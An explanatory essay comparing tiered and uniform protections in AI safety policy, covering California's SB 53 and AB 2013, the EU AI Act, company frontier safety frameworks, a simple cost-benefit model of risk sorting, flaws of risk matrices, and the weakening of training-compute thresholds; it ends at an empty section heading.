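# Tiered and Uniform Protections in AI Safety Policy

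## What risk tiers are and how they differ from uniform rules

AI safety policies commonly group models, data, uses or activities by estimated risk and set stricter requirements for the riskier groups. Each group is a risk tier, with its own set of requirements. A uniform protection applies to every item in scope, regardless of its estimated risk. Laboratories that handle pathogens have used risk tiers for decades. AI companies and legislators have developed most of theirs since 2023.

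California has both a tiered law and a uniform one. The uniform law, Assembly Bill 2013 from 2024, covers generative AI systems (software that produces text, images, audio or video) that a developer offers to the Californian public, paid or free. The developer must post a summary of its training data covering at least twelve items, such as where the datasets came from and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The text, archived online in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), has no size threshold, so a two-person start-up must cover the same items as the largest laboratory. The law has narrow exemptions for security tools, aircraft operation and defence systems provided only to federal bodies. The AI company xAI sued to block even this fairly mild requirement, and in March 2026 a court refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds, according to Bloomberg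 Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

Senate Bill 53, which the state enacted a year later, covers only developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), which leaves out most developers, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Covered developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days. Those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million the year before must also write, publish and follow a full plan for managing catastrophic risk.

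### The five parts of a tiered scheme

SB 53 has two thresholds, which create three tiers, including the one below both. It is a convenient example because it clearly shows the five parts that any tiered scheme needs: the thing being sorted, the proxy, the threshold, the body that classifies, and the requirements for each tier.

This scheme sorts models first and then, through the revenue test, companies. Other schemes sort datasets, laboratory work or uses of a technology. The choice matters because the same language model can be used in a spam filter and in software that ranks job applicants. A scheme that sorts uses can put these in different tiers, while a scheme that sorts models assigns one tier to the model behind both.

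Tiers also require a choice of what to measure. Risk usually means how likely a harm is combined with how bad it would be, and nobody can measure that directly in a model before its release. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by outcomes: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. But the law sorts models by training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute serves as a proxy, a measurable substitute for the risk itself.

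Some reasons for choosing such a proxy appear in California's statute, which requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The factors it must weigh include whether a developer can tell before training if the law will cover it, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A proxy could do well on all of these and still be only loosely related to danger.

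The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses a longer chain of proxies for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Training compute stands in for capability, and capability stands in for risk. A model belongs in the upper tier, "systemic risk", if it has "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission's text of *Article 51* presumes that any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train has them.

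A threshold is the value or description that separates one tier from the next. A numerical threshold leaves little to argue about once everyone agrees on how to count, but it can become outdated, and the Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP figure when progress in algorithms or hardware makes that necessary. Jurisdictions can also set different numbers. A model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's.

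Descriptions are closer to what people worry about. One threshold in an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy was the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Someone has to decide how much help is "significant".

The fourth part is the body that classifies. Under SB 53, the developer adds up its own computing operations and revenue. The EU procedure for general-purpose models involves both the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) and the European Commission. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for the upper tier, or of learning that it will. According to the Commission's text of *Article 52*, the provider may argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then decides. The Commission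 can also designate a model on its own initiative. A provider that objects to the designation must wait at least six months and present new reasons before asking for a reassessment.

The last part of a tiered system is the requirements attached to the tiers, and without them the sorting protects nobody. Requirements range from a notice on a website to a ban. Some tiers, commonly the lowest, have no requirements of their own.

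### Three systems that supply most of the evidence

Company safety frameworks are the newest of the three. AI companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The number more than doubled during 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). These frameworks sort models mostly by testing what they can do. Nine of the twelve have capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic named its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, after the biosafety levels of laboratories. The company that built the model classifies it. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber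 capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on internal evaluations and expert assessments. Outside checks on such judgements are inconsistent. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

Popular accounts of the EU AI Act describe four risk tiers for uses of AI. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* lists them as unacceptable risk (such as social scoring), high risk (recruitment software), limited risk (chatbots) and minimal risk (spam filters). Legislators did much of the sorting in advance by listing banned and high-risk uses in the law. Providers do some of the rest by stating what their systems are for. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, a provider may also conclude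 that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, if the system meets the Act's conditions and the provider documents its reasoning. General-purpose models fall outside the four tiers, according to *Risk levels*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. They have a separate two-tier arrangement, with a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute.

Biosafety levels, the oldest of these systems, sort laboratory work. Each level, from 1 to 4, is a set of practices, equipment and building features. They are easily confused with risk groups, which also run from 1 to 4 but rank pathogens by the danger they pose. The two numbers can differ for the same pathogen, since growing a virus in quantity carries more risk than testing a sample in which the virus is already dead. National authorities or expert bodies usually rank the pathogens, and the laboratory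 assesses its planned work. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* calls for a risk assessment before any activity begins and for safety measures that match the risk in each case.

### What "uniform" can mean

People who argue about uniform rules often have different rules in mind. A uniformly strict regime holds every item to the requirements that a tiered scheme would reserve for the most dangerous. Every microbiology laboratory would work at biosafety level 4, for example, or every developer of a small language model would write the catastrophic-risk plan that SB 53 requires of the largest companies. A uniformly light regime gives everyone the same modest duty and nothing more, as AB 2013 does when taken by itself.

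The third meaning is a common minimum, a set of uniform protections that apply at every tier. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are an example. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all providers must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

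People switch between these meanings without anyone noticing. The objection that uniform rules would overwhelm small developers is serious against a uniformly strict regime, but it has much less force against a common minimum that requires a few days of paperwork. The objection that uniform rules are too weak for the most dangerous models applies to a uniformly light regime but not to a strict one, and it doesn't apply in the same form to a common minimum with stricter tiers above it. Defenders can make the same mistake when they say that a uniform rule gives developers no threshold to stay below. A common minimum with tiers above it still has thresholds, and developers still have whatever reasons they had to stay below them.

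Even a uniform rule has a boundary, because it applies only to items in scope. The European Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, so the duties for "all" providers start at a compute threshold a hundred times lower than the one for systemic risk. *Article 53* also exempts providers of openly licensed models with public weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Only the copyright policy, the training summary and cooperation with the authorities are therefore required of every provider.

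A tiered scheme can also lack a minimum standard that applies to every tier. According to the European Commission, the Act introduces no rules for its lowest tier, minimal risk, and the vast majority of AI systems now used in the EU fall into that tier. Other laws still apply to these systems, so whether people are left unprotected at the lowest tier can depend on legislation unrelated to the tiers.

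### Three ways a tiered scheme can fail

When crossing a threshold brings heavier duties, developers have a reason to stay below it. Threshold gaming is changing the item, the measurement or the threshold to stay in a lower tier without lowering the risk. It does not include making a model safer to earn a lower tier, which the rules were presumably meant to encourage. One easy form of gaming would be to keep selling a versatile AI system but add a line to the terms of service forbidding high-risk uses. Under the Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification, such a line is not enough to keep the system out of the high-risk tier, according to the law firm Freshfields.

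Even a classifier acting in good faith can place a high-risk item too low (under-classification, a false negative) or a low-risk item too high (over-classification, a false positive), and it may be unable to tell which error it has made. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" when it revised its safety policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. It supported a longer trial in a physical laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In doubtful cases Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards, accepting some chance of over-classification to avoid under-classification. Uniform rules require no sorting but can produce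 the same mismatches on a larger scale, because strict rules treat every harmless item as dangerous and light rules treat every dangerous item as harmless.

The remaining failure is neglect of the low tiers. The original classification may have been correct, but protections can become inadequate if the risk at the bottom grows, or if many small risks add up, while rules and attention stay fixed on the top. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it stated in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. For now, the law encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents with models below the 10^26 threshold.

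## When sorting by risk is worth its cost

Any tiered scheme will sometimes put a dangerous item in a lenient tier. The reason to accept this is that strong protection imposes a burden every time it is used, and most of the items it would cover would never have hurt anyone. Whether reducing that burden outweighs the damage from mistakes depends on a few quantities, and simple algebra shows how they trade off.

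### The case for tiers

One reason to sort by risk is that time and resources are limited. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, starts from this point to explain why policymakers want to deal with threats according to their size and urgency. *Reducing the Regulatory Burden*, an Australian government research paper, applies the same reasoning to inspections. Auditing a company has fixed costs, so a regulator that checks large companies more often can cover more of an industry's output for the same money.

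Tiers also reduce the burden on low-risk work. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo that followed an expert meeting at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out that safeguards are often costly and keep people from using AI as they want. For example, a filter that refuses questions about viruses also refuses them when they come from biology students. If only the riskier systems carry such safeguards, people who use other systems keep more of the benefit.

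The memo's main argument is that tiers make a company decide in advance which levels of risk are serious or unacceptable and what it will do on reaching them. Otherwise, the company has to decide when a finished model is waiting for release and competitors are close behind. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be worst for the most capable systems. They want classification to start before training, based on forecasts of what the model will be able to do. A company that expects a dangerous model can then protect it against theft from the first day of training, which it couldn't do if it waited for tests on the finished model. Published tiers also let outsiders see how much risk a company is accepting on their behalf.

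Legislators write uniform rules in advance too, so the argument from timing gives less reason to prefer tiers than it seems to. Tiers add an agreed response to levels of danger that no model has reached yet. Imposing that response on every model today would be odd. A company that writes its own tiers can also rewrite them later, so the strength of its commitment depends on what prevents it from doing so.

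### Lighter rules for smaller firms

Economists studied regulatory tiers, mostly lighter rules for small firms, long before AI companies had any. *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) models a regulator that taxes firms to reduce the harm they do to others, where collecting the tax is costly for both the firm and the agency. The paper claims that when compliance costs large firms less per unit, tiered rules can be Pareto-superior to uniform ones, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses, but only "under certain circumstances".

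Whether the government can see each firm's type matters a great deal. Kaplow (2017) notes in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* that Brock and Evans assume it can, so no firm ends up in the wrong tier. In Kaplow's own model, the government sees only how much each firm produces. Some firms then hold their output at the threshold to stay exempt, and it can be best to exempt no firms, however expensive compliance is. One reason is that expensive compliance makes firms produce less, which is partly a gain if even regulated production does some harm.

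*Does Size Matter?* (Bradford, 2004) sets out the basic arithmetic for exempting small firms. Suppose a rule costs a firm 100 to read and set up, plus 1 for each unit of its size, and prevents harm worth 3 per unit. The rule costs more than it saves for any firm smaller than 100 / (3 − 1) = 50 units. But exemptions also have costs. Somebody has to write and police them, firms have to work out whether they qualify, and some will rearrange their business to qualify. Bradford concludes that if these costs are high enough, it is better to regulate even the smallest firms.

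Evidence suggests that lighter rules reduce the compliance burden on small firms. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang measured the share of the wage bill that firms spend on compliance tasks. The share is highest at firms with around 500 employees, where it is about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. In a brief for the Cato Institute (2024), the same researchers attribute the pattern to fixed costs, which large firms spread more thinly, and to tiering, which shields small firms. These figures don't measure how much harm the exempt firms cause.

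The analogy with AI holds only in part. Bradford's calculation works because the benefit of regulating a firm shrinks towards zero as the firm shrinks. That is true of a minimum wage, because a firm with fewer employees has fewer people to underpay. It is doubtful for AI, where a small team could release a dangerous model. California's SB 53 uses both kinds of sorting. Its revenue test is meant to identify the firms that can afford the paperwork, and its compute test is meant to identify the models that could do the most damage. Economies of scale can justify the revenue test, but the compute test is justified only if it identifies those models well enough.

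### A model of the trade-off

Suppose that a share p of a large number of items, which could be models, datasets or laboratory projects, is high-risk. Strong protection imposes a burden of e per item, including staff time, delay and lost usefulness. It prevents an expected loss of h on each high-risk item and l on each low-risk one. Assume that e lies between l and h, so that the expected loss prevented exceeds the burden only for high-risk items.

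If every item gets strong protection, the average net benefit per item is:

p(h − e) − (1 − p)(e − l)

Under tiers, somebody sorts the items first, at a cost of k each, and only those in the upper tier get strong protection. The sorting misses a share m of the high-risk items (under-classification) and wrongly flags a share f of the low-risk ones (over-classification). The net benefit is then:

p(1 − m)(h − e) − (1 − p)f(e − l) − k

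Subtracting the second expression from the first shows that uniform strong protection is better when:

p·m·(h − e) + k > (1 − p)(1 − f)(e − l)

The left side is the damage from missed high-risk items plus the cost of sorting. The right side is what sorting saves by sparing the low-risk items it correctly recognises.

This example uses made-up numbers, not estimates for AI or any other technology, to show how the formula behaves. Suppose 5% of items are high-risk (p = 0.05), with h = 1000, e = 10 and l = 2. Sorting costs 0.5 per item and wrongly flags 10% of low-risk items (f = 0.1). Uniform protection then yields 49.5 − 7.6 = 41.9 per item. If sorting misses 5% of high-risk items, tiers yield more, at 47.03 − 0.76 − 0.50, or about 45.8. The two yield the same amount at a miss rate of about 12.8%.

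Suppose that developers learn to game the scheme, and a tenth of the high-risk items that it would have caught slip into the lower tier. The miss rate rises from 5% to 5% + (0.1 × 95%) = 14.5%. Tiers now yield about 41.1, so uniform protection does better, even though the test and the dangers are unchanged. Firms in other fields adjust to stay under thresholds, so a miss rate measured before a rule takes effect may understate the rate afterwards.

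The break-even miss rate moves a long way when a single number changes:

| Change from the example | Break-even miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.8% |
| High-risk items are rarer (p = 1%) | 67% |
| High-risk items are more common (p = 20%) | 2.7% |
| The prevented loss is ten times larger (h = 10,000) | 1.3% |
| Strong protection is cheaper (e = 4) | 2.4% |
| Sorting costs ten times as much (k = 5) | 3.7% |

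Tiered protection can be worthwhile even with very poor sorting if dangerous items are rare and the protection is burdensome. It needs excellent sorting if missing a dangerous item would be disastrous, or if the protection is so light that exempting people from it saves little. The burden of a safeguard is therefore worth estimating before debating thresholds, and for some safeguards it is small.

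Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat all patients, treat none or test first. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives a standard formula for this choice, with the same structure as the one above except for the cost of the test. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, fever alone justifies treating a child where malaria is endemic if no test is available, because the disease can kill and treatment is fairly cheap. If a test is available, it is worth using only if the result could change the decision. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* applies the same reasoning to tuberculosis. Doctors should treat patients without further testing if they are so likely to have the disease that treatment would still be the better choice after a negative result.

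In the worked example with a 5% miss rate, sorting is the best of the three options when between 0.14% and 11.8% of items are high-risk. Below that range, strong protection isn't worthwhile even for flagged items, and above it, everything should get strong protection without a test. In what Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity," a long laboratory trial can leave the answer as unclear as before, in which case it adds cost and delay without helping anyone choose a tier.

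A scheme can also reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers, which place borderline systems in the higher tier and are wider where measurement is less precise and where the danger is greater. In the example, each percentage point off the miss rate saves 0.495 per item, while each extra point of false alarms costs 0.076. A buffer would therefore be worth having even if it added six points of false alarms for every point of misses it prevented. With a more expensive safeguard, far fewer extra false alarms would be justified.

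### How coarse categories put risks in the wrong order

The discussion so far has assumed two clean groups, but in practice someone has to sort the items, often using a risk matrix. This is a table with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that these tables can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

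In a simple rating scheme, likelihood and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A risk that is high on both is rated "high", one that is low on both is rated "low", and a mixture is rated "medium". A nuisance with likelihood 0.6 and severity 0.1 is therefore rated medium, with an expected harm (likelihood times severity) of 0.06. A risk that scores 0.45 on both is rated low, yet its expected harm is about 0.20, more than three times as much.

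Moving the lines doesn't fix this. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. When likelihood is plotted against severity, risks of equal size lie along a downward-sloping curve, because half the likelihood with twice the severity gives the same expected harm. The cell borders are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow that curve, and wherever they cross it, some risks end up on the wrong side. Cox therefore requires only that every risk in the top category be larger than every risk in the bottom one. Even this takes at least three categories, because a top cell may not share an edge with a bottom cell, so a matrix that sorts items into just two tiers can't meet the standard.

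The errors are worst when severe events are rare and mild ones common, as with many hazards. Suppose likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. Then every risk that the small matrix rates as medium is smaller than every risk it rates as low, and a manager who dealt with the medium risks first would do worse than one who chose at random. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. He also calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

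How much this matters in practice is less certain. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's argument on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition under which matrices would be expected to fail. Yet the matrix ranked the real infections in the right order. The researchers got a reversal only after adding hypothetical infections from a curve they had fitted to the data. The matrix did group very different real risks together, since the largest risk rated "low" was a thousand times the smallest with that rating. The researchers advise using a matrix to inform decisions but not to determine them.

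Ratings of dangerous biology can go wrong in the same way. Rozell compares two imaginary bioterrorism agents, each scored from 1 to 6 on accessibility, transmissibility and virulence, with 3 and 4 counting as medium and 5 and 6 as high. Agent A scores 3, 3 and 6, and agent B scores 4, 4 and 4. In words, A is medium, medium and high, while B is medium throughout, so A looks worse. If the three factors multiply, as they might when each stage of an attack depends on the others, A comes to 54 and B to 64. (Rozell prints 36 for A, a slip that leaves the order unchanged.)

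An example in the Oxford memo shows how hard it is to keep such tables consistent. Caputo and colleagues suggest that society might accept a minor harm at a likelihood of 85% and a serious harm at 1%, but reject the minor harm at 95% and the serious one at 5%. In terms of expected harm, these judgments are consistent only if the serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as the minor one. If it is a thousand times as bad, the acceptable 1% chance of serious harm carries about ten times the expected harm of the unacceptable 95% chance of minor harm. For AI that could help someone make a weapon, the serious harm seems likely to be more than a thousand times as bad as the minor one.

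The memo says that every category should correspond to measured quantities, and Rozell also prefers simple numerical estimates combined with expert judgement. Numerical estimates would remove the reversals the grid causes, but they are hardest to get for some of the risks that worry people most. Caputo and colleagues accept that estimates for some AI risks have unacceptably large error bars. For those risks they propose tiers based on written scenarios, which bring back the coarse categories.

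A single-number threshold, such as one for training compute, avoids the grid's problem, although a poor proxy can still put models in the wrong order. It is as subject to compression as any other scheme, because a model just over the threshold and one far beyond it face the same requirements. Similarly, the lower tier may have an average like l = 2 but contain a few items for which the true figure is 200.

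### What the model leaves out

The formula holds the mix of items fixed, but lighter rules can draw activity into the lighter tier. *Reducing the Regulatory Burden* gives hypothetical cases in which large and small firms compete for the same customers. Uniform regulation yields a net benefit of $4.48 per unit of output. Lighter rules for small firms cut their compliance cost from $11 to $6 per unit and the benefit of regulating them from $10 to $7. If the small firms' share of output then grows from 30% to 35%, the overall net benefit rises to $4.68 per unit. If their share grows to 40%, the net benefit is $4.43, slightly less than under uniform regulation. A five-percentage-point error in forecasting market share could therefore reverse the decision.

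Errors may also occur together. Suppose a system sorts a thousand items a year, fifty of them high-risk, and misses 5% of the high-risk ones. If the misses are independent, two or three dangerous items get through each year on average. If all the sorting relies on one test that works perfectly for nineteen years and fails completely in the twentieth, the average is the same, but all fifty get through in the bad year. The formula gives both cases the same score. Uniform protection has a similar problem, since one flaw in a universal safeguard exposes everything it protects. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, makes a related point about spending: when the effects of protective measures are uncertain and correlated, funding them in order of priority is inconsistent with choosing the set that reduces risk the most.

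Rare catastrophes are a more serious gap for AI policy. The example uses an average loss of 1000 for high-risk items. If one in a hundred of them could cause a loss of a million, the average rises to almost 11,000 and the break-even miss rate falls from 12.8% to about 1.2%. The choice between tiers and uniform protection then depends on a rare event that nobody has observed. Averages are also a poor guide to losses that a society cannot recover from, because good years afterwards don't make up for them. Someone who gives such losses extra weight will want uniform protection at lower miss rates than the formula suggests, provided that the protection works against them.

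That proviso favors tiers when skilled people are scarce. The formula holds only if strong protection works as well on a thousand items as on fifty. Automated safeguards might come close to this, but expert reviewers probably wouldn't, because each would have less time per case. In the example with gaming, uniform protection has a net benefit of 41.9, compared with 41.1 for tiers. If spreading it over every item made it 2% less effective, its net benefit would fall to about 40.9, below that of tiers.

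## Sorting AI models by training compute

When lawmakers wrote the first training compute thresholds in 2023 and 2024, compute was a reasonable guide to what a model could do. By 2026, training runs too small to cross the American thresholds were producing some of the most capable models of the day.

### How to count training compute

Training compute depends on how fast the chips are and how long they run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its peak speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that speed, ten thousand of these chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 operations and about a year to reach 10^26. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely run at their peak speed.

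A developer can also estimate the total from the model's design. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25.

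Deciding what belongs in the total is harder. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Post-training then adapts the model for use, and much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) usually added about 1% to the compute at that time, and other companies often fine-tune a model again after its release, so repeated measurement would be impractical.

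Lawmakers chose the wider definition of training compute. A recital of the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and California's SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But a complete count doesn't solve the problem, because the same amount of compute can add very different amounts of capability in pre-training and post-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A model could gain that much capability with little change in its official compute total.

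The share of compute that goes into post-training has also grown. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimated that reasoning training for o1, an early OpenAI model that works through problems step by step, took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. It also estimated that reasoning training compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Starting from 10% of pretraining compute, reasoning training would catch up in about seven months even if it grew tenfold only every five months. Such growth can't last long, but it explains why a rule that counts only pretraining became outdated so quickly.

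Even the word "operation" is somewhat ambiguous, because a calculation counts as one operation whatever its numerical precision. Chips can calculate with 8-bit numbers at least twice as fast as with more precise 16-bit ones, so the same hardware running for the same time can produce different totals. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post on Anthropic's training compute, had estimated that the company trained some of its Opus models with 3 × 10^26 8-bit operations. He now thinks it probably used 16-bit numbers, which would account for part of his overestimate.

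### Why lawmakers chose it

The case for compute began with scaling laws, the finding that models get better at predicting text, at a fairly regular rate, as developers use more compute to train them. Models that predicted text better also tended to have broader abilities. Heim and Koessler add that compute does well on the practical criteria that reviewers must weigh under California's statute. A developer can estimate it in advance, calculating it costs little, and a company that rents out computing power can check it without learning trade secrets. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold mostly spares developers with little money.

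Caputo (2025) argues that large pretraining runs needed scarce chips and a great deal of energy, so governments could track the companies acquiring them. Governments could also predict roughly how capable the next model would be and prepare for it.

Heim and Koessler thought compute thresholds would be fairly hard to circumvent. For a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer that used less compute to stay below a threshold would generally get a weaker and therefore less dangerous model. They recognised that algorithms would improve but expected the effect to be gradual.

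### What the thresholds trigger

The main rules use one of two numbers:

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in 2025) | 10^26 | Notice to the government, results of safety tests, security for model weights |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate, mitigate risks, report incidents and protect the model |
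| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports, plus a catastrophic-risk plan if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | A safety plan, transparency and incident reports, with a revenue test of $500 million |

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that California's legislature passed an earlier bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Illinois has since joined California and New York in enacting a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

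The EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption, but California's is part of the definition of a frontier model, and no agency can add a model that falls below it. California's law covers a developer once it has trained one model above the threshold, even if most of its models are smaller. But the developer has to publish transparency reports only for the models that meet the definition.

Proposals in Congress put more weight on the developer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, as setting tiers based on developer size. The bill's sponsor said it focuses on the largest developers and the most advanced models. By December the three major bills were a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim,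 Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The definition of "advanced" matters more under such a licensing system than in a transparency law, because a model that falls outside it needs no approval.

Another draft, which circulated in October, set the threshold at 10^25. David Sacks, a technology investor who attributes the draft to Anthropic, objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That would depend partly on the bill's other tests. With a revenue test like California's, a start-up could train a model above 10^25 and still avoid the heaviest duties.

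### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published an essay on how to measure AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The fullest account of the essay, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, adds that many of the models took far less. The total includes post-training, as backslashN notes, so California's wider definition doesn't bring these models above the threshold.

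The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and perhaps Opus 5.5, having exceeded 10^26. If they did, SB 53 still covers Anthropic as a developer and applies to its largest models. It would miss the next largest models, some of which were at the frontier when they came out.

Kaplan says better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in capability than larger training runs have. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run. But according to 机器之心, he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Much of that compute never appears in the total for any one model.

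*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability level that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. A fixed compute threshold therefore misses increasingly capable models each year, even if every developer counts operations honestly and nobody tries to stay under the threshold.

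Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the threshold for large developers should be lowered to 10^25. Algorithmic progress of sixfold a year would cancel out this tenfold reduction in about fifteen months. To keep the threshold at the same level of capability, a regulator would have to cut it by more than 80% every year. The sixfold figure is an average, though, and progress can come in jumps. Nesov guesses that improvements that became available in 2026 are together worth about a threefold increase in compute.

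backslashN worries about what this means for international agreements. One proposal, called Plan A, would let countries share algorithmic advances openly because inspectors would be watching every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If dangerous models need less compute than its designers assumed, smaller clusters that nobody watches become a threat sooner. Nesov replies that everything depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities really need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a threefold gain in efficiency means that matching it still takes 10^26, which is a very large project for anyone trying to hide it.

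### Ordinary models above the threshold

Compute thresholds can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more developers can afford a training run of a given size, so a fixed threshold covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Kumar and Manning projected total AI training compute, then divided it among models of different sizes using the pattern of earlier years.

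Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached broadly similar conclusions with a different method. It projected the size of the largest training run from hardware spending, computing power per dollar, and the length of the run. It then estimated how many models would appear each year and how much less compute each would use than the largest. In the median scenario, about 30 notable models exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if AI is very profitable for many companies.

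These counts cover notable, publicly known models and include each training run once. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, for example, because DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3 more training. A law that counted every variant separately would cover more models.

Anthropic's disclosure gives some reason to think the forecasts are too high. The median scenario assumes that the compute used in the largest run will keep growing 4.6-fold a year, and the historical data include outsiders' estimates for models whose developers published no figure. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, says that outsiders have tended to overestimate the compute used to train its models. If other companies have also found ways to do more with smaller runs, fewer models will cross 10^26 than in either forecast. That would reduce the paperwork but worsen the problem of models that the threshold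 misses.

Two hundred models above 10^25 could all be dangerous, so a large count doesn't prove over-classification. Heim and Koessler describe reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they achieve the same capability with less compute. It might need to rise if experience shows that models of a given size are fairly harmless, if society gets better at withstanding attacks, or if the rules begin to burden developers who can't afford them. A legislature that watches only the number of covered models could easily raise the threshold when the danger was a reason to lower it.

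A regulator could keep the number of covered models steady by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This suits a regulator with a fixed number of staff. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a competitor trains one ten times larger, even though it might then fall below the threshold. Developers would also find it harder to plan, because another company's training run could change which tier their model belongs to.

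### Pretraining loss as an alternative

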